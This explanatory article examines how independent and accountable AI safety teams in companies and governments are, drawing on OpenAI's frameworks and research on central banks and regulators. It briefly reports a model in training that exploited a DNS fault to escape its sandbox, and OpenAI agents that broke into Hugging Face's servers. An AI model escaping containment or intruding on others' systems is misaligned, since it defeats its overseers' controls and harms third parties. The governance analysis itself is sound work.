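# Independence and accountability of AI safety teams in companies and governments

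## What AI safety teams do and who decides around them

An AI safety team is a group inside an AI company or a government that assesses the risks of AI systems and advises on, or decides, what developers may train, use or release. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a small number of companies build. The dangers it looks for include models helping amateurs make biological weapons, breaking into well-defended computer networks, and getting around their developers' controls. The decision-makers, who have the final say over training, use and release, are executives, a board, ministers or a president. Safety teams seldom have the final say, and they usually report to people whose plans would be disrupted by a bad finding.

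Some people with "safety" in their job titles do other work. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, listed research teams that worked on making models reliable and obedient to human intent, platform teams that wrote and enforced the rules for users, and a "preparedness" team that forecast and measured dangerous capabilities. Only the preparedness team was a safety team in the sense used above. OpenAI dissolved it in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage.

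### Frontier safety policies

Many AI companies publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out in advance what the company will do if a model reaches a dangerous capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which a company sets risk thresholds, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards are missing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most also contain a timetable for tests and some arrangement for oversight. Companies set these rules early because the arguments for going ahead will sound better once a model is finished and a competitor has just released one than they did a year before.

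OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the whole job without a person when connected to the right equipment. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. The framework instructs OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would suffice.

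That last instruction became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The post also set out the stronger safeguards that OpenAI would require. The policy therefore had a practical effect, but OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and chosen the safeguards that would count as enough.

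A company can also rewrite its own rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole document by August 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of many companies' policies, concluded that providers keep discretion at the key decision points, that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions, and that some commitments have weakened over time without a clear justification. Legislators have begun to narrow this freedom by expecting companies to have a framework, although the companies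 still draft it themselves. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under a California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Four jobs between training and release

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's progress into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, OpenAI's own staff use it for practical work. In external deployment, it goes to customers and the public.

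The early stages matter as much as the last one. Internal deployment can mean giving a model access to the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post on the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a test just before release comes too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal deployment. OpenAI has since moved towards that view. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful behaviour). Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, which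 aviation and nuclear power already use.

A meaningful review requires four jobs: measuring the risk, recommending a response, deciding what to do, and checking afterwards that the organisation did it. One person could do all four, but that is a problem if the person wants the model finished, and much of the argument over safety teams is about which jobs to give to someone else. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes this division of labour in detail, unlike the November post.

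Measurement begins with automated tests. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what it can do. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, they can turn to slower methods, either expert attempts to elicit the capability or laboratory studies. A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test, so the framework treats any one-off result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Even this first job therefore requires judgement, and the people exercising it could be pressured.

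The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which makes the recommendation. The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it may ask for more tests. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a second report, which covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works against it, and how much risk remains. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones.

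The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, can accept or reject the advice, and accepts any remaining risk. The framework states that the advisory group has no power to "filibuster", so the leadership can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The November post describes the group's role more loosely, saying only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with it. The same post gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

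People often forget the fourth job, but an incident on September 20, 2026 shows why it matters. OpenAI had already decided to cut its training systems off from the internet, but a model in training exploited a fault in the configuration of the domain name system, the internet's address book, and gained limited access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The failure was in carrying out the decision, and nobody had overruled a safety recommendation. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order, but someone must still have the authority and the nerve to give that order.

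OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out useful routine checks, all of which the company carries out on itself. OpenAI is to investigate incidents, decide every six months whether the safety report for its most capable models needs an update, and assess the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has failed to adhere to the European code, it must draw up a plan to correct the failure.

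### Inside a developer, inside a government, or outside both

Most of the people who do these jobs work for the developer, which hires them, pays them, and decides how much computing power and staff time their tests receive. At OpenAI, the leadership also appoints the members of the advisory group and can reject its recommendations. In return, internal safety teams can examine a half-trained model, read the internal records and talk to the engineers, often months before anyone else knows that the model exists.

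A minister or agency head appoints the leaders of a government AI safety team. Its staff are public employees, and its money comes from the public budget. The minister can shelve the team's advice, and a company can decline to cooperate, including on testing its models, unless a law obliges it to. In 2024 OpenAI voluntarily agreed to work with the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain on emerging risks, as SD Times reported in *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. When OpenAI revised its framework the following spring, The Decoder noted that safety evaluations were still voluntary in both countries, while the EU's AI Act would require risk assessments for powerful models.

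The remaining possibility is an organisation that belongs to neither. This is an outside evaluator rather than a safety team as defined above, but it can do some of the same work, especially measurement. Its own managers hire its staff. Its income may come from donors, grants or the developers themselves, though developer funding brings back some of the dependence that the outside position was supposed to avoid. OpenAI describes such third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, or add evidence to them, and to protect against blind spots. Its framework promises them only where the company deems deeper testing warranted and where they are available and feasible. The developer can disregard an outsider's conclusions and decide how much the outsider sees. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted staff from four outside organisations as embedded assessors, with access that several researchers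 thought much narrower than promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An outsider's main way to influence a developer is to publish its findings, if its agreement allows. The developer may still ignore them, but others can see that it has done so.

### The delegation problem

In each of these positions, someone relies on a party who knows more and may want something different. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. For example, a house buyer pays a surveyor because she cannot judge the roof beams herself. If the surveyor gets most of his work through the estate agent, who wants the sale to go through, she has reason to doubt a clean report. She cannot settle that doubt by reading the report more carefully, because she still cannot judge the beams.

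With frontier models, the difficulty occurs at least twice. The public, and the politicians who act for it, rely on a company's executives to say whether a model is safe enough. The executives know far more about the model, but they also want revenue and want to stay ahead of their rivals. If they are wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who never had a say. That harm could be large. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

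The executives in turn rely on the safety team, whose members know more about the tests than they do and have their own interests. A tester who hopes for promotion may soften a finding. Another, who expects to be blamed for a missed danger but not for a delayed product, may report that she cannot rule a danger out. Such a report is sometimes right, and OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, without direct evidence that they had crossed it. A chief executive without the relevant expertise will find it hard to tell whether a tester is being prudent or protecting herself.

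Protecting a safety team from its superiors keeps executives from pressuring it to report what they want to hear. It doesn't help them hold the team accountable for the quality of its work, and may make that harder. If a chief executive can't dismiss a tester for an unwelcome result, dismissing one for sloppy work also becomes harder, because the tester will say the result was the real reason. Nearly every power that executives could abuse, including control over the team's budget and the power to overrule it, is also a way to correct a team that has gone wrong.

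### How far to protect the people who check

Insulation means rules that stop decision-makers from punishing a safety team, cutting its resources or overruling it because they dislike its findings. How much insulation should a team have, and for which of the four jobs? A team might be free to measure and publish as it sees fit but have no power to stop a release. Giving it a veto would grant it much more authority and need a stronger justification.

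Argument alone will not settle how independent AI safety teams should be, because it is plausible both that a team will give in to its superiors and that a protected team will start to pursue its own aims. But other institutions faced similar choices before AI companies did. Governments have shielded central bankers from elections, and NASA, aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and banks have had to decide how much to protect the people who check their work or that of the firms they oversee. Some of these arrangements failed badly, and it matters whether they failed because of too little protection or too much.

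How much independence a safety team should have may also depend on who would otherwise be in charge. A minister who overrules a safety team may have to defend the choice to parliament, the courts and eventually voters, while a chief executive with a compliant board may not have to defend it to anyone. If independence partly substitutes for accountability higher up, a company's team needs more of it than a government's, though it is also harder to see who would grant it. The issue became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers. The company cited a breach of trust, while one of the researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety first (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

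## What makes a safety team independent

Whether a safety team is independent depends on whom it is supposed to be independent of and in which part of its work. For example, a team can be free of pressure from the chief executive but still depend on the engineers for every log and test account it needs.

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) treats a regulator's independence from politicians as separate from its independence from the firms it regulates, since both groups have reasons and means to pressure it. A government AI team also needs both kinds of independence. Its minister may not interfere, while the company whose model it wants to test decides how much it sees. For a company's own safety team, the two relations are the same, because the executives who employ the team also run the project it is checking.

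*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) defines an agency's political independence as the degree to which it makes day-to-day decisions without threats or inducements from politicians, and without taking their preferences into account. By the same standard, a tester who writes what she guesses her boss would like to hear isn't independent, even if nobody has ever threatened her. Similarly, an AI safety team is independent of someone in a given job to the extent that this person's wishes don't change how the team does that job. A team's independence can differ across the four jobs, from measuring a risk to checking afterwards.

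### Six features, and how each one fails

Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed American agencies for several signs of independence, including protection from removal, multi-member leadership, and authority to communicate with Congress, rather than sorting them into "independent" and "executive" ones as lawyers often do. A similar list for AI safety teams has six features: appointment, removal, budget, access to information, freedom to report or publish, and power to stop an action. If even one of these is weak, a decision-maker may be able to quiet the team.

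Control over appointments can undo a safety team's other protections, because a chief executive who appoints a compliant person never has to threaten or overrule them. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in central banks, which many governments have made more independent by law since the 1980s. It covers 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, and uses biographies, press coverage and a survey of academic economists to rate how independent of the government each governor seemed at the time. Stronger legal protection was not associated with more independent governors. Where the bank could set monetary policy itself, reforms meant to shield the governor were associated with more political appointments.

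Ioannidou and colleagues connect this to a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of influence rely more on another. Their data cannot show what each government intended, but the pattern was weaker where an outside body constrained the government, for example during accession to the European Union. This implies that the better a safety team's other protections are, the more an executive gains by choosing who receives them.

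Formal terms of office do little to protect a well-chosen team from removal. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) gives the example of Argentina, where the governor of the central bank had a legal term of four years but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about a year. A short renewable term offers little protection even if nobody can end it early, because the government can wait for it to expire and then choose not to renew it. Hanretty and Koop found few clear dismissals among the heads of European regulators but many cases of governments declining to reappoint them. Portugal, for instance, did not renew the chairman of its competition authority after he had quarrelled with ministers over his aggressive measures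 against former state-owned utilities.

A safety team that is protected from dismissal can still lose its funding. In an OECD survey, 88% of regulators received their budgets one year at a time, which gives whoever sets the budget a regular chance to show displeasure by cutting it. Similarly, an executive who cuts a safety team's computing power can reduce the number of findings it produces without having to dispute any of them.

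Problems with access to information are harder to notice. The company can supply an old version of the model, allow three days for a test that needs three weeks, or provide a summary instead of the logs. The team's members may be honest and well funded, with secure jobs, and still sign a reassuring report because they never saw the worrying evidence. Their good reputation then makes things worse, because readers will trust the report.

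A safety team's freedom to report determines who learns of its findings. If the team may report only to the executive whose project it is checking, that executive may not pass on a bad result. A right to report directly to the board lets the board learn of the result too, if it is willing to hear it. A right to publish lets the public learn of it, but an executive can weaken that right by classifying the details as confidential or by holding the report until after the system is released.

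The last feature is the power to stop an action, and it is debatable whether it belongs on the list. Hanretty and Koop treat an agency's powers as separate from its independence, and they have a point, since a weather forecaster can be wholly independent without the power to ground aircraft. But if a safety team has the other five features and no veto, it can report honestly and the company can still go ahead. Any account of what protection achieves should therefore include the veto, though having one should not count as evidence that the team's findings are honest. If the veto covers only public release, the company can get around it by calling the next release a "limited preview" or by using the model internally.

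### Scoring independence on paper

Political scientists and economists have tried to turn rules like these into numbers. The best-known attempt is the index that Cukierman and colleagues built for central banks in up to 72 countries, covering 1950 to 1989. They scored each bank's legal charter on 16 items, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most). For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and a four-year term scores 0.25. On the appointment of the governor, a bank scores 1 if its own board decides and 0 if one or two ministers do.

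The overall score is a weighted average. Four items about the governor (term, appointment, dismissal and whether she may hold another government office) together count for 20%. Who makes monetary policy and who wins a dispute over it together count for 15%, and how clearly the charter puts stable prices first counts for another 15%. The remaining 50% covers limits on lending to the government, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can make the bank print money. For 1980–89, West Germany scored highest at 0.69, the United States scored 0.48 and Poland scored lowest at 0.10.

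Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adapted the approach to 106 cases in 17 West European countries, across seven fields from electricity to food safety. His index has five groups of items, each worth 20%:

- the position of the agency's head;
- the position of its board members;
- its relationship with government and parliament;
- its control over its money, organisation and staff;
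- its power to regulate.

About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself. The highest score was 0.83.

Both indices are useful for comparing many institutions, but neither transfers easily to AI. Neither has an item for access to information, perhaps because central banks and regulators usually have the legal power to demand the data they need, a power AI safety teams often lack. Gilardi's index also gives an agency more points for having fewer duties to report to government and parliament, so an agency can score higher by being less accountable.

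These indices also average their items, which lets strong protections make up for weak ones, even though a minister who wants to silence an agency will look for the weak one. In the central bank index, dismissal is one of four equal items in a group worth 20% of the score, so a bank whose governor the government can dismiss at will loses only 0.05 out of 1. In Gilardi's index, if the items in each group count equally, an agency loses about 0.07 when a minister can dismiss its head and all its board members at will.

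Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Gilardi and Maggetti call the coding in Gilardi's index "to some extent arbitrary". *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024) presents a replacement for the older central bank index, with weights taken from a survey of 87 people, mostly central bank governors and general counsels.

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop tried to use data to decide how much each rule should count. They took 175 regulators worldwide and inferred formal independence from many separate rules, much as an examiner infers mathematical ability from answers to different questions. A rule counts for more if it separates agencies with many protections from agencies with few. The method of appointing an agency's head did not fit the pattern well enough, and Hanretty and Koop left it out of the formal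 scores for their European study. Their approach is statistically reasonable, but it measures which rules tend to appear together in statutes. It can't establish which rule does most to protect an agency, and the evidence on central bank governors suggests that appointments matter a great deal.

### From paper to practice

All these scores describe formal independence, the protection written into charters, contracts or statutes. Actual independence is the extent to which an organisation's findings and conduct are free from outside pressure in practice. Cukierman and colleagues found evidence that the two might differ widely. Argentina's central bank scored 0.40 on their legal index for the 1980s, well above Britain's 0.27, although its governors changed with the finance ministers. Across the whole sample, there was virtually no correlation between a bank's legal score and how often its governor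 changed.

*Shall the law set them free?* tests the connection for regulators. Hanretty and Koop collected the dates of office of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies, in the same 17 countries and seven fields that Gilardi had studied. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they combined two signs of it. The first is the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. The second is the turnover rate, which is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive served. An agency counts as independent in practice if its heads serve for a long time and outlast governments.

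An obedient chief executive may also last a long time, so Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 people in their data who had served 12 years or more. Eighteen of them led agencies that had never changed chief executive after a change of government, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. One of the eight was a former Social Democrat who ran Denmark's environmental regulator for years under Conservative-led governments. This makes the measure more believable, but it still captures only independence from politicians and would miss a regulator that did whatever industry wanted.

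Formal independence modestly predicted actual independence once the study allowed for differences between countries. Agencies that were one standard deviation higher in formal independence (a typical difference between two agencies) scored about 0.2 higher in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. The rule of law mattered more than any other factor in the study. A difference in the rule of law about as large as that between Spain and Britain went with an increase of roughly half a point in actual independence. Agencies were also more independent in countries where more parties or institutions had to agree before the government could act against them.

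The finding about formal independence is also somewhat fragile. It narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. Without adjustment for country differences, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. This may be because governments write stronger protections where agencies need them more, which would hide some of the benefit of formal rules in a simple comparison. Gilardi found that regulators had less formal independence in countries where many parties or institutions could block a change of policy, and agencies in those countries are somewhat safer anyway.

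In a smaller comparison of 16 European regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti report that the relationship between formal and actual independence was weak and not statistically significant. Maggetti had judged actual independence from such things as contacts with politicians, moves between politics and the agency, and influence over the budget. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than its formal rules implied, and the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. A modest effect would be hard to detect in 16 cases, so this result does not contradict the larger study. The German and Dutch cases do show that formal protection does not guarantee actual independence and is not always necessary for it.

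I would not conclude that charters are pointless.

Hanretty and Koop point out that a legislature can rewrite an agency's statute, but nobody has a simple way to strengthen the rule of law. Formal rules only partly determine how independent an agency is, but they are the part reformers can change.

### Caputo's proposal for AI companies

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposed bringing such rules inside AI companies. He started from OpenAI's attempt to make its board responsible for safety. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Caputo concluded that protection at the top was necessary but not enough, and that the people doing safety work lower down needed protection too.

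Caputo found little independence in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. As he described it in October 2024, the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from removal. The group could only make recommendations, which was still true under the 2025 framework. His sharpest criticism was that the board was supposed to be a counterweight to the chief executive, but it learned about risks from groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

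OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* presented the Safety Advisory Group as a way to bring together expertise from across the company and prepare the leadership and board for safety decisions, rather than as an independent check. A panel of senior colleagues may do this advisory work well.

Caputo proposed protection from removal, board ratification of appointments, and a fund for safety work that does not depend on the company's continued growth. The fund would let staff stand up to the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. He accepted that these changes would slow decisions and use resources that could go elsewhere, and that American courts had been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons. He replied that a government at least serves the public, while an AI company's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good. He also thought that outside regulation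 would still be necessary.

The board is the weak point. Ratification helps if the directors are willing to refuse the chief executive's candidate, but the events of 2023 showed how quickly directors can be replaced. The fund also has a gap, since a delayed release could still cost safety staff money if they own shares in the company.

### Two bodies scored

The table below compares the Safety Advisory Group with the kind of agency Caputo had in mind on the six features. A score of 0 means no real protection, 0.5 means partial protection and 1 means strong protection. The scores are illustrative and cover only formal rules. The group's scores are historical and follow Caputo's account of 2024.

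| Feature | US Federal Reserve | Safety Advisory Group, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0.5: the president nominates and the Senate confirms, for staggered 14-year terms | 0: the chief executive appoints after consulting the board |
| Removal | 1: only for cause | 0: no stated protection, and yearly rotation |
| Budget | 1: its own income from government securities | 0: no separate fund |
| Access to information | 1: it collects its own data and examines banks | 0.5: it receives the testers' reports, with no stated right to demand more |
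| Freedom to report or publish | 1: it publishes its decisions and reports to Congress | 0.5: it can report to leadership and the board, but not to the public |
| Power to stop an action | 1: it sets interest rates itself | 0: it only recommends |
| Total | 5.5 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Caputo's changes would raise the group's total to about 3.5, with 0.5 for appointment and 1 each for removal and budget. They would not give the group a veto or more access to information.

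The choice of features can affect a total as much as the institution does. The Federal Reserve gets 92% of the available points here, but the United States scored only 0.48 on the index by Cukierman and colleagues, which gives half its weight to limits on lending to the government. The gap between the two bodies compared here would remain under most reasonable changes to the scores, but a difference of half a point between two AI companies would mean very little.

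### A veto without data, and data without job security

A safety team that can block any release and whose members have secure jobs, but that cannot see test results or run its own tests, would score 5 out of 6. Yet it can judge a model only by what the developers choose to tell it. How much this matters depends on what happens if the team does nothing. If the release goes ahead unless the team objects, the developers can avoid a veto by withholding anything that would give it a reason to object. If the release needs the team's approval, the team can refuse until the developers provide the data.

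A safety team that can see everything, including the training logs, is well placed to find problems, but it will struggle to report them if the chief executive can dismiss any member at any time. Its warnings deserve particular attention because the people who give them are risking their jobs. Its reassurances are much weaker evidence, because a reader outside the company can't tell whether a clean report means that the model is safe or that the testers were afraid of being dismissed.

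## What it means for an independent team to be accountable

Protecting a safety team's members from dismissal for reporting bad news makes their reassurances more believable, but only if someone can also find out whether they did the work well. People usually call this accountability, but they also use the word for almost any quality they like in an institution. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

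Suppose a tester reports that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. She is accountable for that report if, for example, a committee of the board can make her explain how she tested the model, ask why she stopped after three days, conclude that three days was too short, and give the next evaluation to someone else. Bovens includes consequences because without them she would only be supplying information. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen usually can't enforce their findings, but parliament can take up a finding and press the minister to act.

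Accountability differs from transparency, because a company can publish a long safety report that nobody has the right to question. It also differs from responsiveness, which means taking people's wishes into account beforehand, for instance by asking users which risks worry them most. Control is broader than accountability and includes orders and financial incentives that involve no explaining, such as a chief executive telling testers to finish by Friday. Courts and professional associations can judge people they cannot instruct, and an independent safety team needs forums of this kind.

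### Answering for work without taking orders

A safety team can give its reasons in writing. Ideally it publishes its method before it has any results, so that others can check whether it later changed the method to suit them. Directors or legislators can question the team's head in a hearing, and auditors can repeat a sample of the tests. If a government team has legal powers, courts can check how it uses them. If the head serves a fixed term, an authority can replace a weak head when the term ends but can't remove a good one over a single finding.

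These arrangements can put pressure on the team if the forum questions only unwelcome findings. A team that faces a hostile hearing after every alarming report, but never after a reassuring one, will soon learn to write reassuring reports. The forum should therefore also examine some reassuring reports, preferably chosen at random, and judge each report by its method rather than its conclusions.

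Secrecy makes accountability harder. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist that they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, so elected representatives can't judge their work until a bank fails. AI safety teams have the same problem, since a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen might help someone to make one. A small forum with access to the confidential record is a partial solution, but the public then has to trust the forum.

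It may also be unclear who should answer for a mistake. A report on a model passes through testers, authors, an advisory group and an executive, and each can blame the others. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". When a medical error harms a patient, a disciplinary tribunal can work out what each doctor did wrong, but AI testers don't yet have an established profession with such tribunals.

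### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

A distinction that economists drew for central banks helps answer how much freedom a safety team should have. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Debelle and Fischer wrote that a bank has goal independence if it can choose the aims of monetary policy, and instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence. It agreed an inflation target with the government and then decided how to meet it. The US Federal Reserve had a vague mandate, which gave it considerable freedom over goals as well.

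Debelle and Fischer argued that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence. They worried that insulated central bankers would focus on inflation and pay too little attention to the jobs and output lost in reducing it. Their main example was Germany's central bank, which didn't have to account for itself to the legislature. They estimated that in the early 1980s Germany lost about 3.6% of GDP in output for each percentage point it took off inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8%. A few recessions can't prove that weak accountability caused the difference, but the worry also applies to AI safety teams, since testers who expect blame only for missed dangers have a similar reason to be one-sided.

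For AI, the goal is an acceptable level of risk, and the means include the tests that show whether a model meets it. In an invented example, a legislature might decide that no model may have more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills over 50 people. The safety team would estimate the chance for each model, and nobody could tell it what estimate to reach. OpenAI currently both sets the acceptable level of risk for its own models and estimates whether they meet it.

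The division is less clear than it is for central banks, because inflation is measured and published, while the team has to estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened. Suppose its evidence is compatible with any chance from one in a million to one in a thousand. Whether it reports the model as safe then depends on how bad it thinks it would be to call a dangerous model safe or a safe model dangerous, so its measurement includes a judgement about goals. The team should report the whole range, and whoever sets the limit should also decide how sure the team has to be that a model is below it.

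### The democratic objection

The case against letting safety staff set the limit themselves goes as follows:

1. How much risk people should bear for the benefits of an AI model is a value judgement, which tests can't settle.
2. Anyone who makes that judgement for the public needs authority from the public.
3. Safety staff don't have this authority, because a company hired them or a minister appointed them.
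4. Safety staff therefore shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

Deciding whether to release a model involves values. Two people may agree that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster and still disagree about releasing it, because one cares more about the diseases it might help cure.

The claim that an independent team needs authority from the public is also plausible. Voters can remove a government, but as Tucker points out, they can't vote out unelected officials. The Cato Institute's *The Unaccountability Trap in Government* adds that policymaking bodies designed to get around the democratic process encourage political passivity. However, AI executives have no authority from the public either. The objection is therefore a reason for an elected legislature to set the limit, not a reason to prefer a chief executive's judgement to a safety team's.

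A legislature could also give safety staff some public authority by statute, as it does for central bankers. A team doesn't need that authority to measure risks and publish the results, because neither activity decides what the public must accept. A team with a veto is only applying the law when it blocks a model for exceeding a legal limit. But if nobody has set a limit, the team sets its own whenever it decides whether to use the veto.

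### When a legislature should delegate

Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when a democracy may hand power to officials whom politicians can't direct. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone doesn't justify it, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A better reason is that politicians may need to make a promise they will later be tempted to break, and an insulated official whose reputation depends on keeping it is less likely to give in.

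Commitment problems occur throughout government, so Tucker adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. He wrote them for public agencies, and the right-hand column of the table below applies them to an AI safety team with the power to block a release.

| Tucker's condition | AI safety team with a veto |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Mostly fails: thresholds use loose wording and seldom state a level of risk |
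| Public preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Partly meets: few people want an engineered pandemic, but they disagree about what to give up to prevent one |
| There is a problem of keeping a commitment | Meets: a promise to pause is hardest to keep when a model is ready |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Fails on the tools: tests can miss dangerous capabilities |
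| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Fails: blocking a release affects who benefits, who bears the risk and who leads the industry |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | A government team can meet this; a company team usually fails |
| Public esteem can bind officials to the goal | Uncertain: researchers care what their peers think, but the peers often can't see the work |

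A legislature could fix some of these failures by setting a clear limit and giving one of its committees access to the team's records, but it can't make unreliable tests reliable. A team that only measures and publishes avoids most of the difficulty, because it resembles the expert adviser that Tucker offers as the alternative to delegation. His principles therefore support protecting measurement much more strongly than they support a veto.

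Tucker also has rules for designing an agency once a legislature has decided to create one. Its policymakers should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. Politicians may keep the power to override the agency, but only if the statute says so and they disclose each use to the legislature and the public. AI companies could adopt a version of this last rule now by requiring the chief executive to give the board and a regulator written reasons for rejecting a safety team's advice. The team would still lack a veto, but the chief executive would have to answer for the decision.

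### A test on competition authorities

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) tested whether agencies make better decisions if they are independent and accountable. They used 315 yearly observations, from 2005 to 2014, of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. These authorities investigate cartels and abuses of market power.

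Koop and Hanretty measured the quality of competition authorities using the one-to-five-star ratings published by the trade publication Global Competition Review. The ratings combined its editors' views with a survey of people who dealt with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists. Koop and Hanretty scored formal independence from politicians on 18 statutory items and formal accountability to politicians on 11. The accountability items included duties to submit plans, budgets and annual reports, and parliament's power to question the authority's head.

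The independence and accountability scores were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16 that could easily be chance. This supports the idea that an agency can have plenty of both. An authority that was average in every respect had a predicted 20% chance of earning at least four stars. That chance rose to just over 40% if its independence was in the top fifth, but fell to 11.6% if its accountability was instead. These estimates allowed for differences in staff, legal powers and the general effectiveness of government. Koop and Hanretty had also expected independence to help more where accountability was strong, but they found no clear evidence of this.

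The result for independence is encouraging, although countries that protect their regulators may differ in ways the study didn't account for. Formal protection wasn't essential, since Germany's cartel office rose from four stars to five despite scoring well below average for formal independence.

The result for accountability is weaker, because it wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Most of the accountability items were also routine paperwork. In Bovens's terms, a duty to send parliament an annual report is only the beginning of accountability, since nobody has to read the report or ask about it. The study therefore doesn't show whether a well-informed committee improves an agency's work by questioning its handling of a particular case. Koop and Hanretty suggest that reporting duties may take up time, or that agencies may anticipate what politicians want to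 hear. They still think accountability to politicians may be worth some loss of quality, because it keeps the agency's decisions connected to voters. For AI safety teams, the study is a reason to put less effort into general annual reports and more into questions about specific evaluations.

### Meta's Oversight Board

All the agencies in that study had a statutory basis, but most AI safety teams work for private companies. The closest precedent may be the Oversight Board that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its decisions about whether to remove posts. The Board's members are outside experts. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to their broader recommendations, but it can reject them.

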